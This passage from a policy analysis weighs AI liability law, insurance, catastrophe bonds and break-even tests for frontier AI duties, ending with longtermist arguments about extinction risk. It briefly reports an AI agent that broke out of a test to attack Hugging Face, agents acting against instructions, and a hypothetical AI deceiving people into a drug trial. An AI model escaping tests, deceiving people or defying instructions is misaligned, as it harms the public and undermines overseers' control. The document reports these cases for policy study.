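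Other harms have no identifiable victim or no traceable cause. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concedes that lawsuits can't deal with political disinformation. And no court would make Meta pay if, in a scenario he imagines, it released an open model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and this pushed OpenAI to rush out a system that caused harm.

### What insurers cover now

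Insurance could help people who are harmed collect more compensation, but developers can't buy enough of it. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that many ordinary cyber and general liability policies already cover some losses involving AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude certain AI incidents, though an exclusion is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a hacker used AI. Others sell AI-specific policies, but most cover a narrow set of risks. In 2025 OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its potential lawsuits might require, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

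Insurers lack records of past AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous. They also usually rely on claims being independent, as house fires mostly are, but a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government to help build a stronger market. Without one, a business may avoid a useful AI product because it can't insure against the product's mistakes, which is another cost of uncertain liability.

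### What the proposed remedies would cost

One proposal would use catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors who already take on hurricane and earthquake risk. A developer would pay them a yearly return, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes that expected payouts would be 2% of the cover each year. Investors would want an additional four to six times that amount for taking on a poorly understood risk, so developers would pay 10–14% of the cover each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy $350–500 million of cover.

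Expected payouts on that cover would be only $7–10 million a year, so the developers would pay about $40 million a year for someone else to bear the risk. The cover would be enough to pay for at most a twentieth of the damage the NotPetya worm caused. The bonds could encourage safety before any disaster, because their price would depend on an independent score of each developer's precautions. But if a poor score added two percentage points to the price, a developer with $100 million of cover would pay only $2 million more a year. The bonds would affect behaviour much more if the market grew to the $3–5 billion that AI Frontiers describes as possible.

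Compulsory insurance would go further. A company has little reason to insure fully by choice, because part of the premium pays for losses it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go on losses that someone with $30,000 in assets would never have paid. Weil therefore wants legislators to require cover that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money.

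At the prices AI Frontiers assumes, requiring 15 developers to carry $1 billion of cover each would cost $1.5–2.1 billion a year. Expected payouts would account for $300 million of that. The remaining $1.2–1.8 billion is at least 18 times the middle estimate for complying with all four duties. Some of that money would pay investors to bear a risk that now falls on victims, but it is a lot to spend on cover that would meet only a tiny fraction of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster.

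Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken precautions when they can't. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest that checking a frontier model is much harder.

Weil's other remedy is to make developers pay for disasters their systems risked causing but didn't. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, in which 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If a court also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Each victim would then receive another $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm they suffered.

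Punitive damages are also a transfer, so their social cost is mainly extra litigation and the caution that courts' mistakes cause. Those mistakes could be large, because a jury that put the risk at 2% instead of 0.2% would award $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The award in Weil's example is also too small if most risky deployments never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be ten times larger.

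American courts would have to change their approach to allow any of this. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times the ordinary damages. Weil's award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the change, and he accepts that the method fails if small, revealing accidents seldom come before large ones.

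A government backstop instead limits what a company owes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. The two layers now provide about $16 billion in total, and Congress decides how to handle losses above that.

Under the same cap, AI developers would pay at most 1.6% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, while a developer worth $800 billion with no cap could pay up to 80%. If such a disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the cap would leave taxpayers or uncompensated victims to bear $984 million of the $1 billion expected yearly loss. That sum is also a transfer, but the cap would remove most of the developer's financial reason to prevent the disaster. Weil rejects the model for this reason. He argues that regulators can make up for weak incentives at nuclear plants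 with strict rules because they know how to make a plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe.

The federal terrorism insurance programme is a milder kind of backstop. Insurers must offer cover, the government pays most losses above a threshold, and in many cases it recovers the money through surcharges on later premiums. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) put the programme's outlays at $4–7 million a year. They want an AI version of its yearly estimates of losses from hypothetical attacks. One of these estimates, for an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. Such estimates wouldn't make any developer pay more, but they could help insurers set prices.

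### The law in late 2026

The penalties in California's and New York's frontier laws, at most $3 million per violation, are too small to replace damages. A Florida jury awarded more than $240 million in 2025 over one fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, according to EconoFact. So most of the financial threat to AI developers comes from general law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls suits under existing laws a key way for victims to get redress while federal legislation moves slowly.

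Courts are only starting to work out how that law applies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. California's suit of 16 November is closer to the concerns of the frontier laws because it alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI,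 alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The case could help settle whether existing law covers an agent that breaks out of a test.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, who also reports experts' warnings that US law may not cover agents that act against instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects fights over who should pay. Several proposals in Congress try to answer that question:

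- The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue as they do over a defective toy (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).
- A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
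- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- A Senate draft under negotiation in September would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, while overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. In exchange, victims couldn't sue them over customers' misuse of their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" and says it should in principle encourage companies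 to be open about their practices.

A liability shield is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the lawsuits it rules out would have. By the middle estimate, a yearly outside audit prevents 1.7% of the reachable loss, so lawsuits could prevent more even if their deterrent effect is modest. The case for a shield is stronger if victims would rarely win misuse cases anyway, because the public would then give up little. Under Ball's version, people could also still sue developers over agents that cause harm on their own.

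### Liability alone or with other duties

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, with other rules filling the gaps. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and a regulator has to set rules before anyone knows how a system will fail, whereas a jury decides afterwards, with evidence about what went wrong. He also argues that strict liability rewards developers for inventing new precautions, while a regulator or a negligence court can usually demand only established ones.

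van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see a smaller role for tort law, mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Their strongest argument concerns harm too large for any company to pay for. Weil's punitive damages would only partly solve that problem.

Liability can also discourage developers from testing their models for risks. A developer that tests a model and finds a fault creates a record that it knew about the risk, which a victim's lawyer can use to seek punitive damages, while a developer that never ran the test has no such record. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because the public depends on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that governments need rules that apply before harm occurs, as well as a way to award damages afterwards.

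An evaluation duty addresses this problem, since a developer that must test can't protect itself by staying ignorant. Liability gives the developer a reason to act on the results. Ramakrishnan suggests strengthening the link between testing and liability by charging extra damages to developers that failed to investigate and disclose harm, or that had no independent auditor. The published frameworks could also help. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not merely what was common. A developer would struggle to justify skipping a test its rivals routinely ran.

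Lawsuits also uncover information that regulators may miss. To prove negligence, lawyers have to search for evidence of what a company knew, and the resulting publicity can deter a company more than the damages do. Strict liability weakens this effect because victims can win without that evidence.

### Open models and small developers

Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from those models, or from modified versions, for five years after release. Critics object that strict liability would stop developers from releasing open-weight models.

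Strict liability could block releases that do more good than harm. Suppose an open model is worth $300 million a year to its users, earns its developer nothing and has an expected harm of $20 million. Society gains $280 million from the release, but a strictly liable developer expects to lose $20 million and gain nothing, so it keeps the model private. A court applying a negligence standard could weigh the users' gains. Weil would instead keep strict liability and subsidise valuable releases, which works only if the government can identify them and will pay.

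Without compulsory insurance, small developers have the least to lose, so a firm with $50 million faces the same penalty for $5 billion of harm as for $50 million. But requiring insurance would make it too expensive for some of them to operate, even if their models were worth having, as Shavell warned in his 2005 paper. An insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous abilities would spare most small firms, because few can afford to train a frontier model.

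### How much harm a new liability rule would prevent

The table is the author's synthesis, and its percentages are judgements. They are based on a rule that makes it easier for victims to sue but does not require insurance or add new punitive damages. Ordinary losses are those included in the narrow test, and disasters are the additional losses included in the wide test.

| | Low | Middle | High |
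|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses for which victims could win and collect | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Disaster losses for which victims could win and collect | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Part of those losses that existing law doesn't already make developers pay | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Harm that developers would prevent if they had to pay for all of it | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| **Ordinary losses prevented** | **0.025%** | **1.2%** | **12%** |
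| **Disaster losses prevented** | **0.0025%** | **0.4%** | **6%** |

The percentage is lower for disasters because they are the losses most likely to bankrupt a developer. If courts decide that existing law covers rogue agents, a new rule would add less, and the estimates would move towards the low case.

Lawsuits would also add to the $8 million a year estimated for developers' own legal work in the middle case. The rule would make developers newly liable for about $44 million of the $740 million in ordinary losses within reach. At 30 cents per dollar of damages, handling those claims would cost another $13 million a year. After a disaster, handling costs would probably be a much smaller share of the damages, because one proceeding could settle thousands of claims.

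## The break-even calculation for each duty

When regulators can't estimate a rule's benefits, they can still work out how much harm it must prevent to cover its cost, and then judge whether it could plausibly prevent that much. This is called break-even analysis. For a frontier AI duty, it means rearranging the formula for net benefit:

**Effectiveness needed = yearly cost ÷ (expected yearly loss × share within the law's reach)**

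A duty that costs $5 million a year and could affect $500 million of expected losses must prevent 1% of those losses to break even. If the required share is above 100%, the duty can't pay for itself even if it works perfectly.

### How agencies use it

OMB strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law review article that criticises the method. The article responds to the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wants agencies to reduce guesswork by using limits from other rules. For example, the value of a statistical life could cap the value of preventing a nonfatal injury.

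In November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed a rule that would require railways, public transport systems and pipelines to manage their cyber risks. TSA put no dollar value on the benefits and used break-even analysis instead. For freight rail, the rule would cost $98 million a year, so to break even it would have to prevent one $1 billion attack every 10 years, one $10 billion attack every 102 years or one $20 billion attack every 204 years. TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs.

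Those intervals may be harder to meet than they sound, because the comparison leaves out how often such attacks would happen without the rule. If a $1 billion attack on freight rail would happen only once in 20 years, no rule could prevent one every 10 years.

Break-even analysis also can't show whether a cheap rule is better than an expensive one. TSA considered a lighter version, mainly incident reporting and response plans, that would cost $12 million a year instead of $308 million. It would break even by preventing one $1 billion attack every 84 years. TSA rejected it because companies were failing to take preventive measures on their own. A proper comparison would need an estimate of how many attacks each version prevents.

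Some agencies adopt rules without a break-even figure. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) set cybersecurity rules for ships and port facilities at a cost of $139 million a year, with no dollar figure for the benefits. The agency said it couldn't predict how many attacks would occur, how much harm they would do, how many the rule would prevent or what companies would do without it. Frontier AI laws have the same four unknowns. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, United States Coast Guard* (2025), a review for Congress, noted the missing estimate without objecting.

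A rough break-even figure would have helped the U.S. Coast Guard with at least one of its choices. Yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems, would have cost $44 million a year more than tests every five years. The Coast Guard called the extra cost prohibitive, but it also cited a 2017 attack that cost one shipping company nearly $300 million. If each attack cost that much, yearly tests would have paid for themselves by preventing one more attack about every seven years.

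Agencies can also appeal to values they can't price. Sunstein (2024) describes how the Department of Transportation defended a rule on rear visibility in cars. The department pointed out that many victims are very young children and that the driver is sometimes a parent, whose lifelong anguish the standard value of a life may not capture.

### What the White House and the courts require

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews major rules, relies on whatever analysis an agency sends it. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 22% put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review, for all reasons, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%. A president who wants a rule can usually get it through review despite a weak analysis.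 OIRA has more influence over narrow, technical rules, because a detailed analysis may support a stricter or looser standard.

Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means that the agency didn't reasonably explain its choices. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulator's data-collection rule, although the regulator hadn't quantified the rule's value in preventing crises. The court wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." That reasoning would suit AI incident reporting well, which also collects information to help prevent rare disasters. Sunstein argued in 2018 that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a break-even analysis, though he thought an agency would be wise to provide one.

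Judges have become less deferential since then. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. That doctrine is separate from the test for arbitrary rules, but its end may encourage judges to examine agencies' reasoning more closely. Courts are still unlikely to strike down a frontier AI rule over unquantified benefits if the agency explains why it can't measure them.

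The duty to prepare an impact analysis comes from Executive Order 12866, which binds federal agencies but not legislatures. The federal guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that the duty applies to a rule with $100 million of costs, benefits or transfers in any one year. The compliance cost of all four duties would fall below that threshold at the middle estimate of $64 million, but the benefits in a wide test would exceed it.

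A federal AI rule faces a different obstacle in Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in 2025. It requires agencies to offset the costs of new rules with savings from cutting old ones, however large the new rules' benefits. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats each rule as permanent and discounts its costs at 7%. A one-time saving of $200 million therefore offsets a permanent cost of only $14 million a year. To offset $64 million a year, an agency would need permanent savings of the same size or a one-time saving of about $914 million.

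The order has exemptions and applies to agency actions, so it doesn't affect California, New York or Illinois. It could affect rules that the Commerce Department would write under a federal statute.

### A single large event

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey implied a 3% yearly chance of a major AI-driven event. The expected loss is $21 million a year if the event kills 50 people and $3 billion a year if it does $100 billion of damage. The table shows the share of that loss a duty would have to prevent to break even.

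| Yearly cost of the duty | Event kills 50 people | Event does $100 billion of damage | $100 billion, counting only American losses within the law's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 23% | 0.17% | 2.1% |
| $50 million | More than all of it | 1.7% | 21% |
| $1 billion | More than all of it | 33% | More than all of it |

The last column assumes that Americans bear 26% of the damage, in line with their share of world output, and that the law could affect 30% of it. Together, these adjustments make the target about 13 times harder to reach. For an event that kills 50 people spread across the world, the American share would be about 4%, in line with population. The relevant loss would then be less than $300,000 a year, and even the cheapest duty would fail to break even.

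A survey question with such a wide definition therefore can't settle whether a duty is worth its cost. It can show that this one type of event isn't enough to justify a duty that costs $1 billion.

### Each duty under both tests

A full calculation uses all the losses the laws could affect. In the middle case, these are $740 million a year in the narrow test and about $29 billion a year in the wide test. The author compiled the table from the middle estimates for costs and losses. The last column gives low, middle and high estimates of what each duty would prevent.

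| Duty | Yearly cost | Must prevent: narrow test | Must prevent: wide test | Would probably prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $6 million | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.1%, 1.6%, 11% |
| Published testing | $23 million | 3.1% | 0.08% | 0%, 1%, 17% |
| Outside evaluation (yearly audit) | $27 million | 3.6% | 0.09% | 0.05%, 1.7%, 16% |
| Pre-release approval, 30-day wait | $4.5 billion | More than all of it | 16% | 0.4%, 8%, 25% |
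| Liability rule | $21 million (narrow), $49 million (wide) | 2.8% | 0.17% | Narrow: 0.025%, 1.2%, 12%; wide: 0.0025%, 0.4%, 6% |

**Incident reporting** passes both tests in the middle case. In the narrow test, it prevents about $12 million of harm a year for $6 million. The cost could well be lower, since the $6 million includes 1,140 hours of staff time per company and the time state officials spend reading the reports. The U.S. Coast Guard assumed that a cyber incident report takes 8.5 minutes, and estimated that reports from the offshore facilities its rule newly covers would cost $2.52 a year in total. That estimate seems to leave out all the work of investigating the incident. The $12 million excludes the value of reports as evidence for later rules, which could add about $5 million a year if legislators acted on the evidence one time in four.

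**Published testing and outside evaluation** fail the narrow test in the middle case, because each prevents less than half of what it needs to. They pass the wide test, with benefits about 12 and 18 times their costs, respectively. They also pass if an official accepts the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics but refuses to put a number on larger catastrophes. The losses they could reduce are then about $2.5 billion a year, and to break even, outside evaluation must prevent 1.1% of them and testing 0.9%. Testing passes only narrowly, since it would probably prevent 1%.

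**Pre-release approval** costs far more than the other duties because delaying each of four new generations of models by 30 days would cost users $4.5 billion a year. The estimates of the harm it prevents assume that tests find 20%, 50% or 70% of dangers, that official approval makes developers act on an additional 10%, 40% or 60% of those findings, and that in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases no other model does the same harm. These estimates are generous in one respect, because approval before public release does little to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

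Even so, a 30-day wait fails both tests in the middle case. In the wide test, it would have to prevent 16% of the losses to break even, but it would probably prevent 8%. A wait of about 15 days would break even, and officials could keep the added delay shorter than that by testing while the developer is still running its own tests. In the narrow test, any wait longer than about nine hours would cost more than it saves.

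The $4.5 billion also leaves out any deaths that delay causes. If each 30-day wait had a 1% chance of postponing the medical treatment in the earlier example, the expected loss would add about $1.4 billion a year.

Governments' existing powers further reduce the benefit of requiring approval. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict at least one model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models that were already public. A licensing law prevents less harm if governments would stop some dangerous models without it, but it still delays all the safe ones.

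**A liability rule** fails the narrow test because its legal and insurance costs exceed the value of the harm it prevents. For each dollar of harm that developers newly have to pay for, the middle estimates assume that they prevent 20 cents' worth, while lawyers, courts and insurers cost 30 cents. On those figures, larger losses make the result worse. The rule could pass only if developers responded more strongly to the threat of damages or if claims became cheaper to settle.

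Liability does better under the wide test because claims after a disaster should cost less to handle. The $49 million figure assumes a handling cost of 5 cents per dollar of disaster damages, in which case the rule prevents about $120 million of harm a year. The rule would fail the test at about 18 cents per dollar, and nobody can rule out a cost that high.

An analyst should judge each duty separately, because gains from one can hide losses from another in the same bill. In the wide test, reporting, testing and audits together produce a net gain of about $1.2 billion a year. Adding a 30-day approval wait would lose about $2.2 billion and give the package a net loss.

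### How small a cut in catastrophic risk would be enough

A second way to run the wide test is to calculate how much a duty must reduce the chance of a global catastrophe to justify its cost. Under Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points over ten years is worth $646 billion. A programme that costs $500 million over ten years would then break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 1.3 million. If we count only Americans alive in 2025, the programme would have to cut the risk by about 1 in a million.

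Whether that is easy to achieve depends on how large the risk is. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies about 1% per decade, so the programme would have to remove about 1/11,000 of the decade's risk. If we instead use the AI sceptics' forecast and assume that a hundredth of their risk falls in the next ten years, the programme would have to remove about 8% of the decade's risk. None of the disclosure duties prevents that much in the middle case. A cautious supporter should therefore compare the required cut with the sceptics' estimate before calling it tiny.

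### Which inputs decide the result

Most of these results depend on the size of the losses that the duties could help prevent. With middle estimates of cost and effectiveness, incident reporting breaks even when those losses reach about $375 million a year. The break-even point is $1.6 billion a year for audits, $2.3 billion for testing, and $56 billion for a 30-day approval wait. Only incident reporting would pass at the wide test's low total of about $630 million.

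A cost-benefit test should also use the average of the possible losses rather than the middle estimate. The high estimate for ordinary cybercrime and fraud within the laws' reach is $13 billion a year, compared with a middle total of $740 million. If an official gave the high figure a 7% chance of being right and the middle one the remaining 93%, audits would break even in the narrow test. Testing would break even if the high figure had a 13% chance. The failure of audits and testing in the narrow test is therefore much less certain than the table suggests, and better records of which models criminals use could reverse it.

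The verdict on pre-release approval is just as fragile in the wide test. The middle case uses the experts' forecast for slow AI progress. Adding only about a 9% chance of their rapid scenario would double the average loss within reach and bring a 30-day wait to break-even. But rapid progress would also make each day of delay more expensive for users, so the chance needed to break even is somewhat higher than 9%.

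The table below changes one input at a time for incident reporting and shows the yearly net benefit.

| Change from the middle case | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $454 million |
| Cost rises to $18 million | −$6 million | $442 million |
| Effectiveness falls to 0.1% | −$5 million | $23 million |
| Losses within reach fall to the low estimate | −$6 million | $4 million |

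The duty fails the narrow test under any one of these changes. It passes the wide test under each change alone, but it would fail if effectiveness and losses were both at their low estimates.

What developers would do without a law has a limited effect on the break-even point, because it changes costs and benefits together. If no developer would buy audits without the law, requiring them would cost $90 million a year and prevent 5.6% of the losses within reach. The audit duty would then break even at $1.6 billion, the same as if the law caused only 30% of the auditing. The break-even point for testing changes somewhat more, because the paperwork costs the same however much testing the law causes. It would fall from $2.3 billion to about $1.8 billion if the law caused half of the testing instead of a tenth.

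The choice of whose losses to count can also change whether a duty breaks even. A Californian official who counted only Californians would include about 12% of the American losses. Incident reporting would then prevent about $1.4 million of harm a year in the narrow test, less than the $2 million a year that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53. An official who counted the whole world would multiply the losses from epidemics by 24, but would also have to count what foreign users lose by waiting for delayed models.

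The discount rate hardly matters over five years, because a steady yearly net benefit is worth only about 10% less at 7% than at 3%. TSA, for example, estimated that its proposed rule would cost $308.4 million a year at 3% and $307.8 million at 7%. The benefits of incident reporting in the narrow test would be worth $54 million over five years at 3% and $49 million at 7%. Even if the whole cost came at the start, the rate would change the result only if that cost fell between those two figures.

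## What arguments from astronomical stakes add

Over centuries, unlike over five years, discounting can reduce almost any benefit to nearly nothing. This matters for the argument that extinction would be so bad because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. Its supporters are mostly longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is an especially important moral aim. Shulman and Thornley give the argument three premises: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. If all three are true, extinction would be an overwhelming loss, and even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth almost any cost today.

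In 2013 Nick Bostrom illustrated the argument with a future he considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each lives to 100, there will be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million of those lives in expectation.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists other estimates before criticising them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that there will be 10^14 future lives if ten billion people stay on Earth for a million years, and 10^36 if humanity settles the Milky Way. They also estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each expected life saved. Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to any catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's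 potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

### Why an impact analysis misses almost all of it

At a 3% discount rate, a benefit 500 years away keeps about one part in 2.6 million of its value. At 2% it keeps one part in 20,000, and at 7% less than one part in 400 trillion.

Bostrom's example has 10 million births a year for a billion years, or 10^16 future lives. At a 3% discount rate, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth only about 33 times one year's benefit, so those lives count as about 330 million. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million is then worth about three lives instead of 100 million, or $47 million at $14.2 million per life. About 95% of that value comes from the first hundred years.

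Analysts would probably leave out even those three lives, because they put a monetary value on reducing people's risk of death, and someone who is never conceived has no such risk.

### Whether to discount future lives

Agencies discount future benefits partly because money can earn a return. A fund that grew by 3% a year would be 2.6 million times as large after 500 years, and could in principle save far more lives than it could today. But no government can guarantee that a fund will stay invested for 500 years, and no sum of money would help after extinction.

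The other official reason is that people prefer benefits sooner. But how people treat their own lives is a poor guide to how much other people's lives matter. At a 3% discount rate, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. By the same reasoning, an official in 1526 could have treated 2.6 million deaths today as no worse than one death then.

Some philosophers defend a discount on different grounds. Harry Lloyd bases one on special obligations, such as those people have to their families. These obligations could justify caring more about one's grandchildren than about strangers in the year 2526. It's harder to see how they justify discounting by a constant percentage each year, since people in 2526 and 3026 are equally strangers to anyone alive now.

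A better reason to discount the future is that humanity may go extinct. The economist Nicholas Stern used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which leaves a 61% chance that humanity survives for 500 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If the two estimates are equally credible, the lower one matters more over long periods because it accounts for most of the chance that anyone is still alive. Over 5,000 years, averaging the two chances of survival gives an effective discount rate of about 0.02% a year. At that rate, the argument keeps most of its force, at least for the next few thousand years.

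In the same analysis, an analyst can refuse to discount lives but still discount compliance costs and users' losses, which are sums of money that people could invest. OMB's method, however, uses one rate for both.

### Whether the argument justifies too much

If a government accepted Bostrom's example, did not discount future lives and valued each at $14.2 million, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth $1.4 quadrillion, or nearly 50 years of US output. Shulman and Thornley say the argument therefore "overshoots". A government that followed it would pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that posed even very small risks. It would build colonies where people stayed permanently and trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts.

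Voters would reject such a programme, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective precautions already pass the test, and additional ones overlap with those already in place and so achieve less.

They don't estimate how much risk the rejected precautions would have removed, so "almost as much" is a judgement, and it may be wrong for AI. If Eli Lifland is right that only many years of slower development would make the risk very small, a policy that stops at the cheap precautions would leave most of the risk in place.

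Ord disagrees that longtermism would require excessive sacrifice. He points out that many moral views give extinction special weight, including some based mainly on the past. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership of 10,000 generations and not want their generation to end it. That view doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. Neither does the view that people matter equally whenever they live, just as believing that people matter equally wherever they live doesn't oblige a country to impoverish itself for foreigners. Moral theories can limit the sacrifices anyone must make, and especially those a government may force on others. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risks is 1% of world output, while Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of US output a year for ten years.

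Shulman and Thornley answer that their objection applies to the argument from the number of future lives, and they accept that other longtermist arguments avoid it. But they say a government can't use those other arguments to work out how much risk a precaution must remove for each billion dollars it costs. This is a fair point about budgets, because an official has to choose between a 15-day and a 90-day wait before release, and a belief that extinction is especially bad could support either.

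Ord also doubts that cost-benefit analysis would be enough outside the United States. Commenting on Shulman and Thornley's paper, he notes that Britain has a fifth of the US population and uses a value of life about a fifth as high. Their package's benefit to Britain would be 25 times smaller, or about $26 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost and that their estimates were deliberately cautious. But even their less cautious estimate of $8 trillion for the US would be only about $320 billion for Britain, so Britain would still need partners.

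Counting foreigners alive today could also fill that gap, because they are most of the people the package would save. The same is true of pre-release approval. In the middle case, a 30-day wait before each release fails the wide test by about $2.2 billion a year, counting only Americans. But it would also save about 3,300 foreign lives a year in expectation, worth some $46 billion if valued like American lives. Foreign users would have to wait too, and nobody has estimated their losses, but counting foreigners could reverse the result without counting future generations.

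### How many future lives a precaution saves

Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral premises for the sake of argument and disputes their arithmetic. He identifies three mistakes.

The first concerns risks in later centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction must average at most about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at about one in six. A government today might lower this century's risk, but it has little control over the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

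The second mistake is to ignore other threats. Humanity could survive a pandemic and still be wiped out by a nuclear war. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. In Thorstad's model, removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to that average, and the gain would be the same if the risk were 1% per century.

Thorstad applies this to a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a hypothetical $250 billion biosecurity programme. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century and the programme affects only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities. The programme still looks reasonable for a regulator, though, because the usual American threshold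 for medical treatment, updated for inflation and growth, is more than $100,000 per year of healthy life.

The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the largest number the planet could support. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

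These corrections greatly change the value of a frontier AI duty. In the middle case, incident reporting cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by about 1 in 1.2 million, which saves about 680 people now alive worldwide in expectation. If we assume, for illustration, that one in a hundred such catastrophes would lead to extinction, the duty would cut the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 120 million, close to the cut in Bostrom's example. The table gives the author's calculation of how many future lives that would save, without discounting.

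| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | Future lives saved by a year of incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: a billion people for a billion years | 10^16 | 85 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill: ten billion people for a million years | 10^14 | 850,000 |
| The same, with a 1% risk of extinction each century | 10^12 | 8,500 |
| The same, with a 20% risk of extinction each century | 40 billion | 340 |
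| Geruso and Spears: falling birth rates | 30 billion | 260 |

In the first row, incident reporting saves future lives at 7 cents each. In the last two rows, counting future people as well as those now alive increases the benefit by half or less.

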